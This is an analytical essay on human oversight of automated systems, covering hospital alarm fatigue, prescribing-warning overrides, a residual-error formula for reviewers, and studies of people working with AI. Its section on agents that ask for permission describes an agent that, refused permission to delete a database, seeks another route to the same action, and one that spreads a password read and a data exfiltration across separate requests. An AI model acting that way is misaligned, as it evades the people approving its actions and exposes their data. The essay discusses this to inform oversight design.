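*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found that responses to the most serious alarms were only slightly slower during busy hours. Some delay would be expected if alarm fatigue dulled people's response to every alarm. The study covered 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 340,000 were technical alarms, which sound when a monitor can't get a proper reading, for example because an electrode is loose.

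Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. The high-severity median rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 67 to 1,000 alarms). Low-severity alarms took one second longer to confirm for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour.

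Technical alarms alone varied from about 100 an hour at 5 am to 350 in the afternoon. If the relationship held over that increase of 250 alarms an hour, the median response time would rise by about 2 seconds for high-severity alarms and 52 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff seem to have prioritized high-severity alarms and let the others wait.

This complicates the usual account of alarm fatigue, in which constant noise makes staff miss the alarm that matters, but doesn't refute it. A median can stay low while a few responses become dangerously slow, as on the Philadelphia ward. The researchers also couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, and confirming an alarm on a monitor doesn't prove that anyone assessed the patient. Busy hours bring more patients as well as more alarms, so workload could explain some of the delay here too.

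Johansson and colleagues also interviewed 20 staff. Some thought frequent alarms delayed responses to clinical alarms in general, while others believed staff still reacted quickly to the most severe ones. A physician with ten years of experience said that when the nurse is away, the assistant nurse and the physician may each assume that the alarm is someone else's job.

Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 intensive care nurses in Taiwan for *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*. Some described sorting alarms in a similar way, saying they rushed to red alarms, which signal an emergency, and widened the alarm limits for stable patients. This can work well, but only if the monitor assigns the right colour, because a patient whose decline sets off only a low-severity alarm may wait.

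Staff also leave many alarms without any visible response. For *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), trained observers watched two intensive care units in Israel. Staff responded to only 65% of monitor alarms in the children's unit and 50% in the adult unit, even though these figures excluded alarms the observers judged irrelevant and counted a glance as a response. The hospital then trained nurses to set the alarm limits, which had been the physicians' job. Response rates afterwards were 69% and 50%, although 90% of nurses in the children's unit and 75% in the adult unit said they felt more confident about setting limits.

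Much of the other evidence comes from nurses' own reports. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, included regardless of quality. In one finding, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue had led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Such surveys are good evidence that nurses find the alarms exhausting, but they can't show how often a nurse ignored an alarm that mattered.

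### Where the 85% to 99% figure comes from

Articles on alarm fatigue often state that 85% to 99% of hospital alarms are false. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, did much to spread the figure. Its *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) gives it as an estimate of the share of alarms that "do not require clinical intervention", and credits a 2011 article in *Horizons*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation.

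Lu and colleagues repeat the Joint Commission's wording. Others have changed it. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, for example, refers to "false alarms (86%-99.5%)". The upper end may come from Atzema (2006), who studied only one group, emergency patients with chest pain, and found that 99.4% of alarms were false. Estimates from other settings are lower. In the studies Paine and colleagues reviewed, 20% to 36% of alarms on adult wards were actionable.

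Replacing "needs no intervention" with "false" greatly overstates the share of false alarms, because an alarm can be accurate and still need no action. In the first Philadelphia study, 75.6% of the intensive care alarms for clinical conditions correctly described the child's state, but only 12.9% were actionable. So 24% of those alarms were false, while 87% needed no action. On the ward, the corresponding figures were 61% and 99%.

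These two problems also need different remedies. Better sensors would reduce false alarms, but a monitor would still correctly report a brief fast heartbeat that needs no treatment. Similarly, a warning tool could correctly flag a dose as unusually high when the physician had chosen it on purpose. The physician would learn nothing from the flag but would still spend time reading it.

Hospitals reported 98 alarm-related events to the Joint Commission between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. The Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but gives no count for it. The factors it did count include alarms that someone had wrongly turned off (36 events), missing or inadequate alarm systems (30) and alarms that staff couldn't hear in all areas (25). An event can have several causes, and reporting was mostly voluntary, so these numbers can't show how often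 alarm fatigue kills patients.

### When overriding a warning is right

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. Doctors override a warning when they order the drug anyway. If a tool's warnings are right 8% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override 92% of them, so a high override rate is not necessarily a sign of carelessness.

Suppose two doctors each receive the same 108 warnings, 99 of which are false. The first checks every warning and overrides the false ones. The second picks nine warnings at random to act on and overrides the rest unread. Both override 92% of the warnings, but the first catches all nine errors, while the second catches fewer than one on average.

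To tell these doctors apart, someone has to look up the patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. Even then, the share of appropriate overrides can be misleading. The second doctor's share would be about 92%, despite about eight mistakes, because most warnings were false. The share of true warnings that each doctor overrode is more informative. It is zero for the first doctor and about 92% for the second.

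Accepting every warning wouldn't be safe either. In Lyell and colleagues' study, students prescribing medicines often left out a safe one because the software had wrongly warned against it. A hospital that punished staff for overriding warnings would encourage this error.

### Agents that ask for permission

AI agents are a new source of approval requests for reviewers. An agent that writes software may ask permission before it runs a command, changes a file or contacts another computer. One task can produce dozens of these requests, and each needs a small sign-off.

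In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve or reject an AI agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". His remarks appear in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

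Brandwine compares them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but lose that discipline after weeks of false alarms. He calls this *normalisation of deviance*, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. Unlike alarm fatigue, it doesn't require frequent alerts. A reviewer who gets two requests a day could also learn that approving them unread has no visible consequences.

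This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, and The Next Web reports no measurements behind it. The hospital evidence supports part of his comparison. In the larger Philadelphia study, nurses with less than a year's experience were among the fastest to respond. But discipline doesn't erode equally for every kind of alarm. Nurses in that study still answered alarms for lethal rhythms in about a minute, and Swedish staff confirmed the most serious alarms in seconds.

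The Next Web also presents Google, Microsoft and IBM as agreeing with Amazon, but their statements are about other matters, not how well people review requests. Google describes agents that handle routine security work at machine speed, and Microsoft's chief executive wants companies to build their accumulated judgement into AI systems. IBM warns that putting people in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

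An approval rate alone wouldn't show whether a reviewer reads the requests. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and someone who approved everything unread would approve 100%. Their decisions would differ on one request every five days, on average.

Brandwine describes a further problem that alarms don't have. An agent that he calls "goal-seeking" may decide to upgrade a database by deleting it and creating a new one. If it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to do the same thing. A reviewer may therefore have to reject the same harmful action in several forms. If the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each attempt, and the chances are independent, the reviewer will catch three attempts in a row only 51% of the time.

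Requests that look harmless individually can also be harmful together. An agent might ask to read a file of passwords and, 40 requests later, ask to send data to an outside address. Either request could be part of an ordinary task, so the reviewer would have to connect the two to see the danger.

### Alarms ask for action, approvals ask for restraint

Alarm research applies only partly to sign-off, because the two put opposite demands on people.

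| | Hospital alarm | Approval request |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must do to prevent harm | Act | Refuse |
| What is usually true | Nothing needs doing | The action is fine |
| What happens if nobody responds | The patient gets no help | The action doesn't go ahead |
| What a worn-out person is likely to do | Ignore it or silence it | Approve it |

Most of the hospital studies measured delay, which is the main danger with alarms. With approval requests, a slow response is usually safer than a fast one, although it can hold up urgent treatment. The response times from Philadelphia and Sweden therefore can't be used to predict how many harmful requests a reviewer will approve. Nurses also have to leave one patient to check on another, while a person approving an agent's actions may only have to read a line of text.

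An approval request may also give the reviewer less reason to pay attention than an alarm does. In the opening example, a flag means the chance of an error is 8% rather than 1%. A system that requests approval for every action gives no such signal, because the request appears whether or not the action is harmful.

The laboratory finding that people adjust to an alert's track record probably applies to approval requests too, because it doesn't depend on what response the alert requires. People learn that most requests deserve a yes, just as they learn that most alarms need no response. They may also still pay attention to serious requests, as they do to serious alarms. A person who clicks through requests to read files may still stop at one to delete a database, if the request makes the deletion obvious.

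The hospital's physician would face both problems on one screen. All 60 daily recommendations need approval, and six or seven also carry a flag that is usually false. The physician approves flagged and unflagged recommendations with the same click, so a single click can dismiss a true warning and authorise the harmful treatment.

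## Does adding a reviewer make the final decisions better?

A reviewer corrects some of a system's mistakes but also replaces some of its correct recommendations with wrong ones. The *residual error rate*, the share of final decisions that are wrong, depends on both effects. A hospital that counts only the errors its physicians catch could believe that review is protecting patients when it is making their treatment worse.

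### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its recommendations wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors. A caught error can still lead to a wrong decision, since a physician who notices that a dose is too high may replace it with one that is too low. If *r* is the chance that a caught error ends in a correct decision, the reviewer fixes a share *cr* of the errors. The remaining errors make up *e*(1 − *cr*) of all decisions.

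The system's other recommendations, a share of 1 − *e*, are correct. The reviewer overrides some of them, at the false override rate *f*. This may do no damage, because a patient may recover just as well on a different antibiotic. If *h* is the chance that a false override makes the decision wrong, the reviewer adds (1 − *e*)*fh* new errors. Adding these to the errors that remain gives:

Residual error rate = *e*(1 − *cr*) + (1 − *e*)*fh*

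A hypothetical reviewer catches 40% of errors and corrects 90% of those. The reviewer also overrides 3% of correct recommendations, and 60% of those overrides make the decision wrong. The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases when this person reviews a poor system, a fairly good one and a very good one.

| Per 1,000 cases | 20% wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 50 | 10 |
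| Errors the reviewer fixes | 72 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Correct recommendations | 800 | 950 | 990 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 24 | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| New errors from those overrides | 14.4 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 142.4 | 49.1 | 24.2 |

With the poor system, the reviewer prevents about 58 wrong decisions. With the fairly good one, errors fall only from 50 to about 49, and with the very good one, they rise from 10 to about 24. The reviewer has the same habits throughout and spoils roughly the same number of correct recommendations each time, because most recommendations are correct in all three systems. But a better system leaves far fewer errors to fix.

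A reviewer helps only if the errors fixed outnumber the errors added:

*ecr* > (1 − *e*)*fh*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *e*)*cr* turns this into a condition on the odds that a recommendation is wrong:

*e* ÷ (1 − *e*) > *fh* ÷ *cr*

For the invented reviewer, the right-hand side is 1.8% ÷ 36%, or 0.05. The reviewer therefore improves decisions only if the odds of an error are higher than 1 to 20, which means the system is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer would have to override fewer than about six in every 1,000 correct recommendations, instead of 30, to improve decisions.

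If the hospital replaced the system that was wrong 5% of the time with the one that was wrong 1% of the time, wrong decisions would fall from 49 to 24 per 1,000. The hospital would be pleased with that improvement and could easily overlook that the new system would have made only 10 wrong decisions per 1,000 without a reviewer.

### The three physicians again

The invented Drs Ames, Boyd and Cole each reviewed 1,200 recommendations, 60 of them wrong. By the same calculation, with the same *r* (90%) and *h* (60%), Ames would leave patients with 67 wrong decisions, Boyd with 161 and Cole with 51, so only Cole would improve on the system alone. Boyd caught as many errors as Cole, but his 240 needless overrides would create 144 new errors.

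These results depend heavily on *h*. If only 10% of needless overrides made a decision wrong, Ames and Boyd would each leave about 40 errors and Cole fewer than 25, so all three would help. A low *h* is plausible where several treatments work about equally well. But in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to detain a defendant, overriding a correct recommendation always produces the wrong answer, so *h* is 100%. A hospital can measure its own *h* only by following up patients whose treatment a physician changed.

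A reviewer who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse on average than the system, however good the system became, because the reviewer could always accept every recommendation. The physician in the earlier calculation, who always used the best criterion, overrode far less often once the system improved, but the invented reviewer in the table doesn't make this adjustment.

People seem to adjust their reliance on a diagnostic aid too little. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a signal detection task with and without an aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty, and compared people's results with the best possible use of the aid. People always fell short of that, most of all when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They hadn't relied on the aid more when it was more reliable or when the task was harder.

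### Averages from hundreds of experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference in performance as *Hedges' g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

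People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The first result is relevant to a hospital that must have a physician decide, however good the software is. A hospital considering whether to add a sign-off to a system that could act alone needs to know how the pair compares with the AI.

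That depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them, by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the design was the same for each task and the AI was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
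|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the two tasks. People who could recognise birds could see when the AI had misidentified one, while people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little basis for disagreeing with it.

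People made the final choice in more than 95% of the systems, as a reviewer does when signing off on a recommendation. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where the pairs scored 0.27 below the better partner working alone. On tasks that involved creating something, the pairs scored 0.19 above the better partner, but that gain was not statistically significant.

We can't predict from the average what would happen in a particular hospital, because results varied enormously between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble the ones organisations use AI for. They included only studies that also measured how the AI performed alone, which leaves out jobs that a person and an AI could only do together.

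Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for these studies, read them and extract the data, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also allowed a comparison with AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected errors.

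Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Studies that gave explanations also showed larger gains over people alone, unlike those in the 2024 analysis. But these comparisons don't show what caused the gains, and studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

### Why people override good advice

Adding a human reviewer can make AI-assisted decisions worse, according to the In-Mind article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*. The article uses the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means making something worse by trying to improve it, and cites examples from medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching and sports betting. It draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*.

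It offers three explanations. People responsible for a decision want to contribute something, and approving whatever the system recommends feels wrong even when it would give the best results. They also underestimate how accurate a system is, even after seeing the statistics. And they may reject advice from an AI that they would accept from a person, which is one form of *algorithm aversion*.

The wish to contribute could be especially strong in sign-off, because reviewers are expected to object sometimes. A physician who has approved 300 recommendations in a row may begin to wonder whether the reviews are useful. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that people with a decision aid tend to follow some of its advice and add something of their own, because they see the arrangement as teamwork. In most cases, they end up giving the aid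 too much or too little weight.

Telling people how reliable a system is may not be enough for them to use it well. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, had 36 people look for financial fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted important information. They told participants that the system was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or told them nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. Departing from the advice of a 90% reliable system is reasonable if a person can tell which 10% is wrong, but otherwise leads to worse decisions.

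Algorithm aversion is compatible with the evidence on automation bias, because a reviewer can reject good advice on one case and follow bad advice on the next. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found signs of both in people who compared pairs of faces with help from a simulated recognition system. Those who trusted the system gained more from its help, but they also seemed more likely to endorse its mistakes. People with the system were less accurate on average than the system alone, whether or not they trusted it.

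In the formula, more trust lowers both *c* and *f*. Training that only makes reviewers more sceptical or more trusting could therefore help in one department and do harm in another, depending on how accurate each department's system is.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment in which recruiters used either a good or a bad AI to assess job candidates. Recruiters with the bad AI departed from its recommendations without improving or worsening the results overall. Those with the good AI intervened often enough to cut accuracy from 85% to 74%. Collins cautions that the researchers had highlighted a different measure of decision quality in their preregistered plan.

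### Teachers who corrected marks

If people always discounted advice from an AI, they would correct its mistakes more readily than a colleague's. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. They then gave their own mark. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient.

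When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their own marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark when they thought an AI had given the harsh one, and 1.4 points when they thought a colleague had. The gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, teachers' beliefs about who had given it made no significant difference.

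So the teachers showed no general aversion to the AI, and a student with an unfairly low mark would have done slightly better if the mark had come from a teacher's colleague instead of the AI. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers left the harsh marks in place because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. That explanation is shaky because the teachers answered the questions about competence after giving their marks, and the paper reports that they rated the AI as less able than a human grader.

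The experiment is also evidence that reviewers help. Every mark started three points away from the fair one. The teachers' own marks were 1.4 to 1.9 points away on average, whatever the label, so the teachers removed between a third and a half of the error. With a list of correct answers in front of them, though, they could have removed all of it.

But every suggested mark was wrong (*e* was 100% in the formula), so the teachers could not make a false override by changing a correct one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same teachers would improve the marks of an AI grader that was usually right.

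### Professionals with better and better AI

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested whether people keep up as AI improves. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as revising a report or analysing a test comparing two web pages. Some worked alone, and others could use one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals then graded the work out of 7.

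Merali compared people and AI on the analytical and writing tasks, which required no outside tools. People alone scored 3.5 on average, and people with AI scored 4.3. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best scored above 6. But people using the best models scored no higher than people using the weakest ones.

| Strength of the model | AI alone | People with AI |
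|---|---|---|
| Weakest | About 3.3 to 3.7 | About 4.3 |
| Strongest | About 5 to 6 | About 4.3 |

People added value when they worked with weak models, but with strong models their results fell well short of what the AI could do alone. Merali concludes that people made the strong models' work worse.

The participants in the experiment used a chatbot while doing the task instead of receiving a finished answer to approve, so the experiment doesn't quite show that reviewers spoil good work. Someone who asked for help with one paragraph may never have seen the excellent report the model would have written if given the whole task. That person underused the model. A manager who had to approve the finished report might have left it alone.

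Pay may also have played a part. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable task and another $15 for a grade of at least 5, so they had no financial reason to aim for 6. But pay can't fully explain the result, because the average grade was below 5. Participants did work faster with better models, taking about 8% less time for each year of progress in AI.

Better AI sometimes improves the quality of people's work. Merali (2024), also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reports an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators. With a tenfold increase in computing power, translators who used the models earned grades 0.18 standard deviations higher and worked 12.3% faster. Perhaps translators can judge a sentence more easily than consultants can judge a strategy.

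### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Field evidence avoids the artificial tasks but makes it harder to know which decisions were right. If a US judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, the defendant has no chance to miss a court date, so nobody can observe whether detention was necessary. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to address this problem and applied them to judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. The data came from one US city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

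Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion to override it, and most of them made override decisions no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Overriding at random makes yes-or-no decisions worse whenever the algorithm is right more than half the time. A judge who overrides at random rejects the same share of right recommendations as of wrong ones, so *c* equals *f*. In a yes-or-no decision, *r* and *h* are both 100%, and the break-even condition reduces to *e* > 50%.

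Judges often override algorithmic recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also describes sentencing research by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when a judge would depart from the algorithm's advice. Black defendants tended to get longer sentences, which may reflect the judges' bias. Discretion can therefore reintroduce prejudice that the algorithm was supposed to reduce, although age or employment could also indicate facts a judge has good reason to consider.

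The overall result doesn't show how much judges differ. A court would do better to find out whose overrides improve outcomes than to apply one policy to every judge. If it took away everyone's override powers, it would lose the good overrides along with the bad ones, and if it encouraged all its judges to use their discretion, it would get mostly bad overrides. But a judge may override only a few cases a month, so it could take years to tell whether good results came from skill or luck.

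Michigan's MIDAS fraud system, by contrast, shows that review can help a lot when a system is bad. The audit found that a much smaller share of accusations were false when a person had reviewed the case. That comparison was rough, but the break-even condition makes a large benefit unsurprising. The system made so few correct findings for a reviewer to overturn by mistake that the reviewer could hardly do worse than the system.

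### Errors that matter more than others

The residual error rate counts a rash from a badly chosen antibiotic and a death from a tenfold overdose as one error each. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood. By that standard, a reviewer who adds errors can still be worth having if they prevent more serious harm.

Suppose that two of the very good system's 10 errors per 1,000 cases are grave and do 100 units of harm each, while the other eight are minor and do one unit each. The invented reviewer again catches four errors, including both grave ones. If 90% of caught errors are corrected and every error the reviewer introduces is minor, expected harm to patients falls by 79%, from 208 units to 44, even though wrong decisions rise from 10 to 24.

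The benefit disappears if the reviewer's own mistakes can be serious too. If one in ten of the new errors does 100 units of harm, for example because a physician withholds an urgently needed treatment, the total rises to about 220 units, which is slightly worse than having no reviewer.

Reviewers may well catch a larger share of grave errors than of minor ones, since some grave errors, such as a tenfold overdose, are easy to see. But many dangerous errors look ordinary. A dose based on another patient's kidney result could kill someone and still look reasonable on the screen. The argument that reviewers catch the gravest errors is therefore stronger for systems whose worst mistakes are obviously wrong.

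Most of the experiments can't show whether adding a reviewer makes the final decisions better, because they report average accuracy. To show that, an experiment would have to weight each error by its consequences and include enough serious errors to measure how many the reviewers caught.

### Facts the system doesn't have

A reviewer may also know something missing from the 2,000 inputs. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* recommends that people and decision aids form a team only when their abilities complement each other. A physician who has talked to the patient meets that condition better than someone who looks at the same photograph as the AI.

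Facts outside the medical records also change the system's true error rate. Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 recommendations against the records and finds 10 errors. In another 20 cases, the recommendation fits the record but is wrong for the patient, who may refuse transfusions or be unable to get to the clinic every day, so the true number of errors is 30. If the physician catches 18 of those 20 and otherwise behaves like the invented reviewer, wrong decisions fall from 30 to about 28. If the hospital judged by the records alone, it would count those 18 catches as needless overrides.

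The improvement is small because the physician still makes the usual needless overrides in other cases. Without them, wrong decisions would fall to about 10. This physician helps a lot when acting on information the system couldn't have, but mostly does harm when overriding it because of a vague feeling that it is wrong.

The Greek teachers raised the same issue in their comments. Some pointed out that an AI grader wouldn't know that a student had been ill or had learning difficulties. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A teacher who raised that child's mark would move it away from the "fair" mark and count as less accurate. But whether mercy belongs in a grade is a value judgement, which we can't settle by measuring error rates.

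A reviewer who overrides rarely, and only for a specific reason, can improve decisions even while catching very few errors. Suppose a physician catches 10% of the very good system's errors and overrides only one in 1,000 of its correct recommendations. With the same *r* and *h*, the number of wrong decisions falls from 10 to 9.7. That is fewer than half as many as the invented reviewer leaves, although the invented reviewer catches four times as many of the system's errors.

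## Which changes help one reviewer catch more errors?

To help its physician catch more errors, the hospital can change the order of the work, add warnings, plant test cases or improve working conditions. Any of these can also change how the physician handles correct recommendations, which outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. Suppose rejecting a correct recommendation does as much harm as accepting a wrong one. Raising the share of wrong recommendations caught by 19 percentage points would then only make up for raising the share of correct ones rejected by one point, since each change affects about 11 of the 1,200 patients.

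### Judging before seeing the answer

In *judge-first review*, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. Reviewers then examine the evidence before the AI can influence what they notice, and have their own answer to compare with the recommendation. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick, habitual decisions and makes people think. Clinicians used other such steps, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs, long before AI.

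It seems to matter when a reviewer sees the AI's recommendation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known early test, showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

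When the AI was wrong, people named the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 27% of the time under the three forcing designs. People with no AI were right 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Across all the meals, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without it, which was not a significant difference. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72% to 67%. That estimate is rough, but in a hospital whose AI was right 95% of the time, a loss anywhere near that size would outweigh a 19-point gain on the AI's errors.

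*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the judge-first procedure by itself. In the study, 240 student teachers at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was that the pupil was not engaged and that the teacher should call on pupils at random.

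Six of the 12 AI recommendations were misleading. On those six, student teachers who judged before seeing the AI's recommendation chose the experts' plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. The judge-first group also copied the misleading advice in full less often (25.8% against 46.8%), and did about as well on those six items as a third group that had no AI.

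### The heart-sound study

A randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had a less favourable result. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%.

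The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Judging before seeing the AI did not improve performance. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI first.

The AI was wrong every time in that block, so these scores are also the shares of its errors that the physicians corrected. How much harm the AI did depends on how well the same physicians would have classified those sounds without it. Neely also notes that this was a laboratory test of one skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly. Still, most of these physicians did not report that an AI had stopped working altogether, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on its reviewers to report a broken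 system.

### Why the results differ

Judging first can protect a reviewer only if their first judgement is good. In the meal experiment, the ingredient the AI missed was in the photograph. In the last block of the heart-sound study, the researchers deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and what they saw on the screen, so a physician asked for an early answer could easily have settled on a wrong one and then defended it. This explanation is speculative, and with only 48 physicians, some of the 13-point gap may be due to chance.

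The favourable result also doesn't isolate the effect of judge-first review, because Buçinca and colleagues combined its results with those of two other designs in their main comparison. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, but that is weak evidence that judging first works on its own. Their comparison group also corrected only 8% of the AI's errors, compared with 65% in the heart-sound study, which left far more room for improvement.

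Another problem arises when the person and the AI make the same mistake. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one procedure, people saw its answer beside the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs.

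When the AI was wrong, people's first answer matched its wrong answer 26% of the time, so nothing prompted them to look again. When the AI's wrong answer contradicted theirs, they kept their own right answer 84% of the time. In total, they corrected 62% of the AI's errors (74% × 84%), compared with 72% when they saw its answers from the start. But they also changed fewer of its correct answers to wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was not significantly different (93.2% against 92.3%).

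The table compares the two orders in all four experiments. The figures for correct advice in the first and third experiments were calculated from the published averages.

| Experiment | Procedure | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | AI shown at once | 8% | About 72% |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Three forcing designs combined | 27% | About 67% |
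| Yan | AI shown first | 37% | 66% |
| Yan | Judge first | 54% | 65% |
| Kokje and colleagues | AI shown at once | 72% | 94% |
| Kokje and colleagues | Judge first, AI shown only if it disagrees | 62% | 96% |
| Heart sounds, last block | AI shown first | 65% | No such cases |
| Heart sounds, last block | Judge first | 52% | No such cases |

If the hospital's physician responded exactly as Yan's student teachers did, judging first would lead the physician to fix about 10 more of the 60 wrong recommendations but get about 11 more of the 1,140 correct ones wrong. The second figure may be due to chance, because the one-point difference on correct advice was not significant and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of roughly 12 points to a gain of about 3.

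Recording a judgement doesn't guarantee that people will stick to it either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-ray examinations before seeing an AI's opinion. After seeing it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

### What judging first costs

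Making a first judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation takes time. At five minutes per patient, a physician needs five hours to make first judgements for 60 patients. Each judgement will also rest on only a few of the 2,000 inputs. When it differs from the system's recommendation, the physician can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the system made an error or the physician missed information it used.

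Participants in the meal experiment also rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its sign-off screen by asking physicians which they preferred might therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can lower performance as well as trust.

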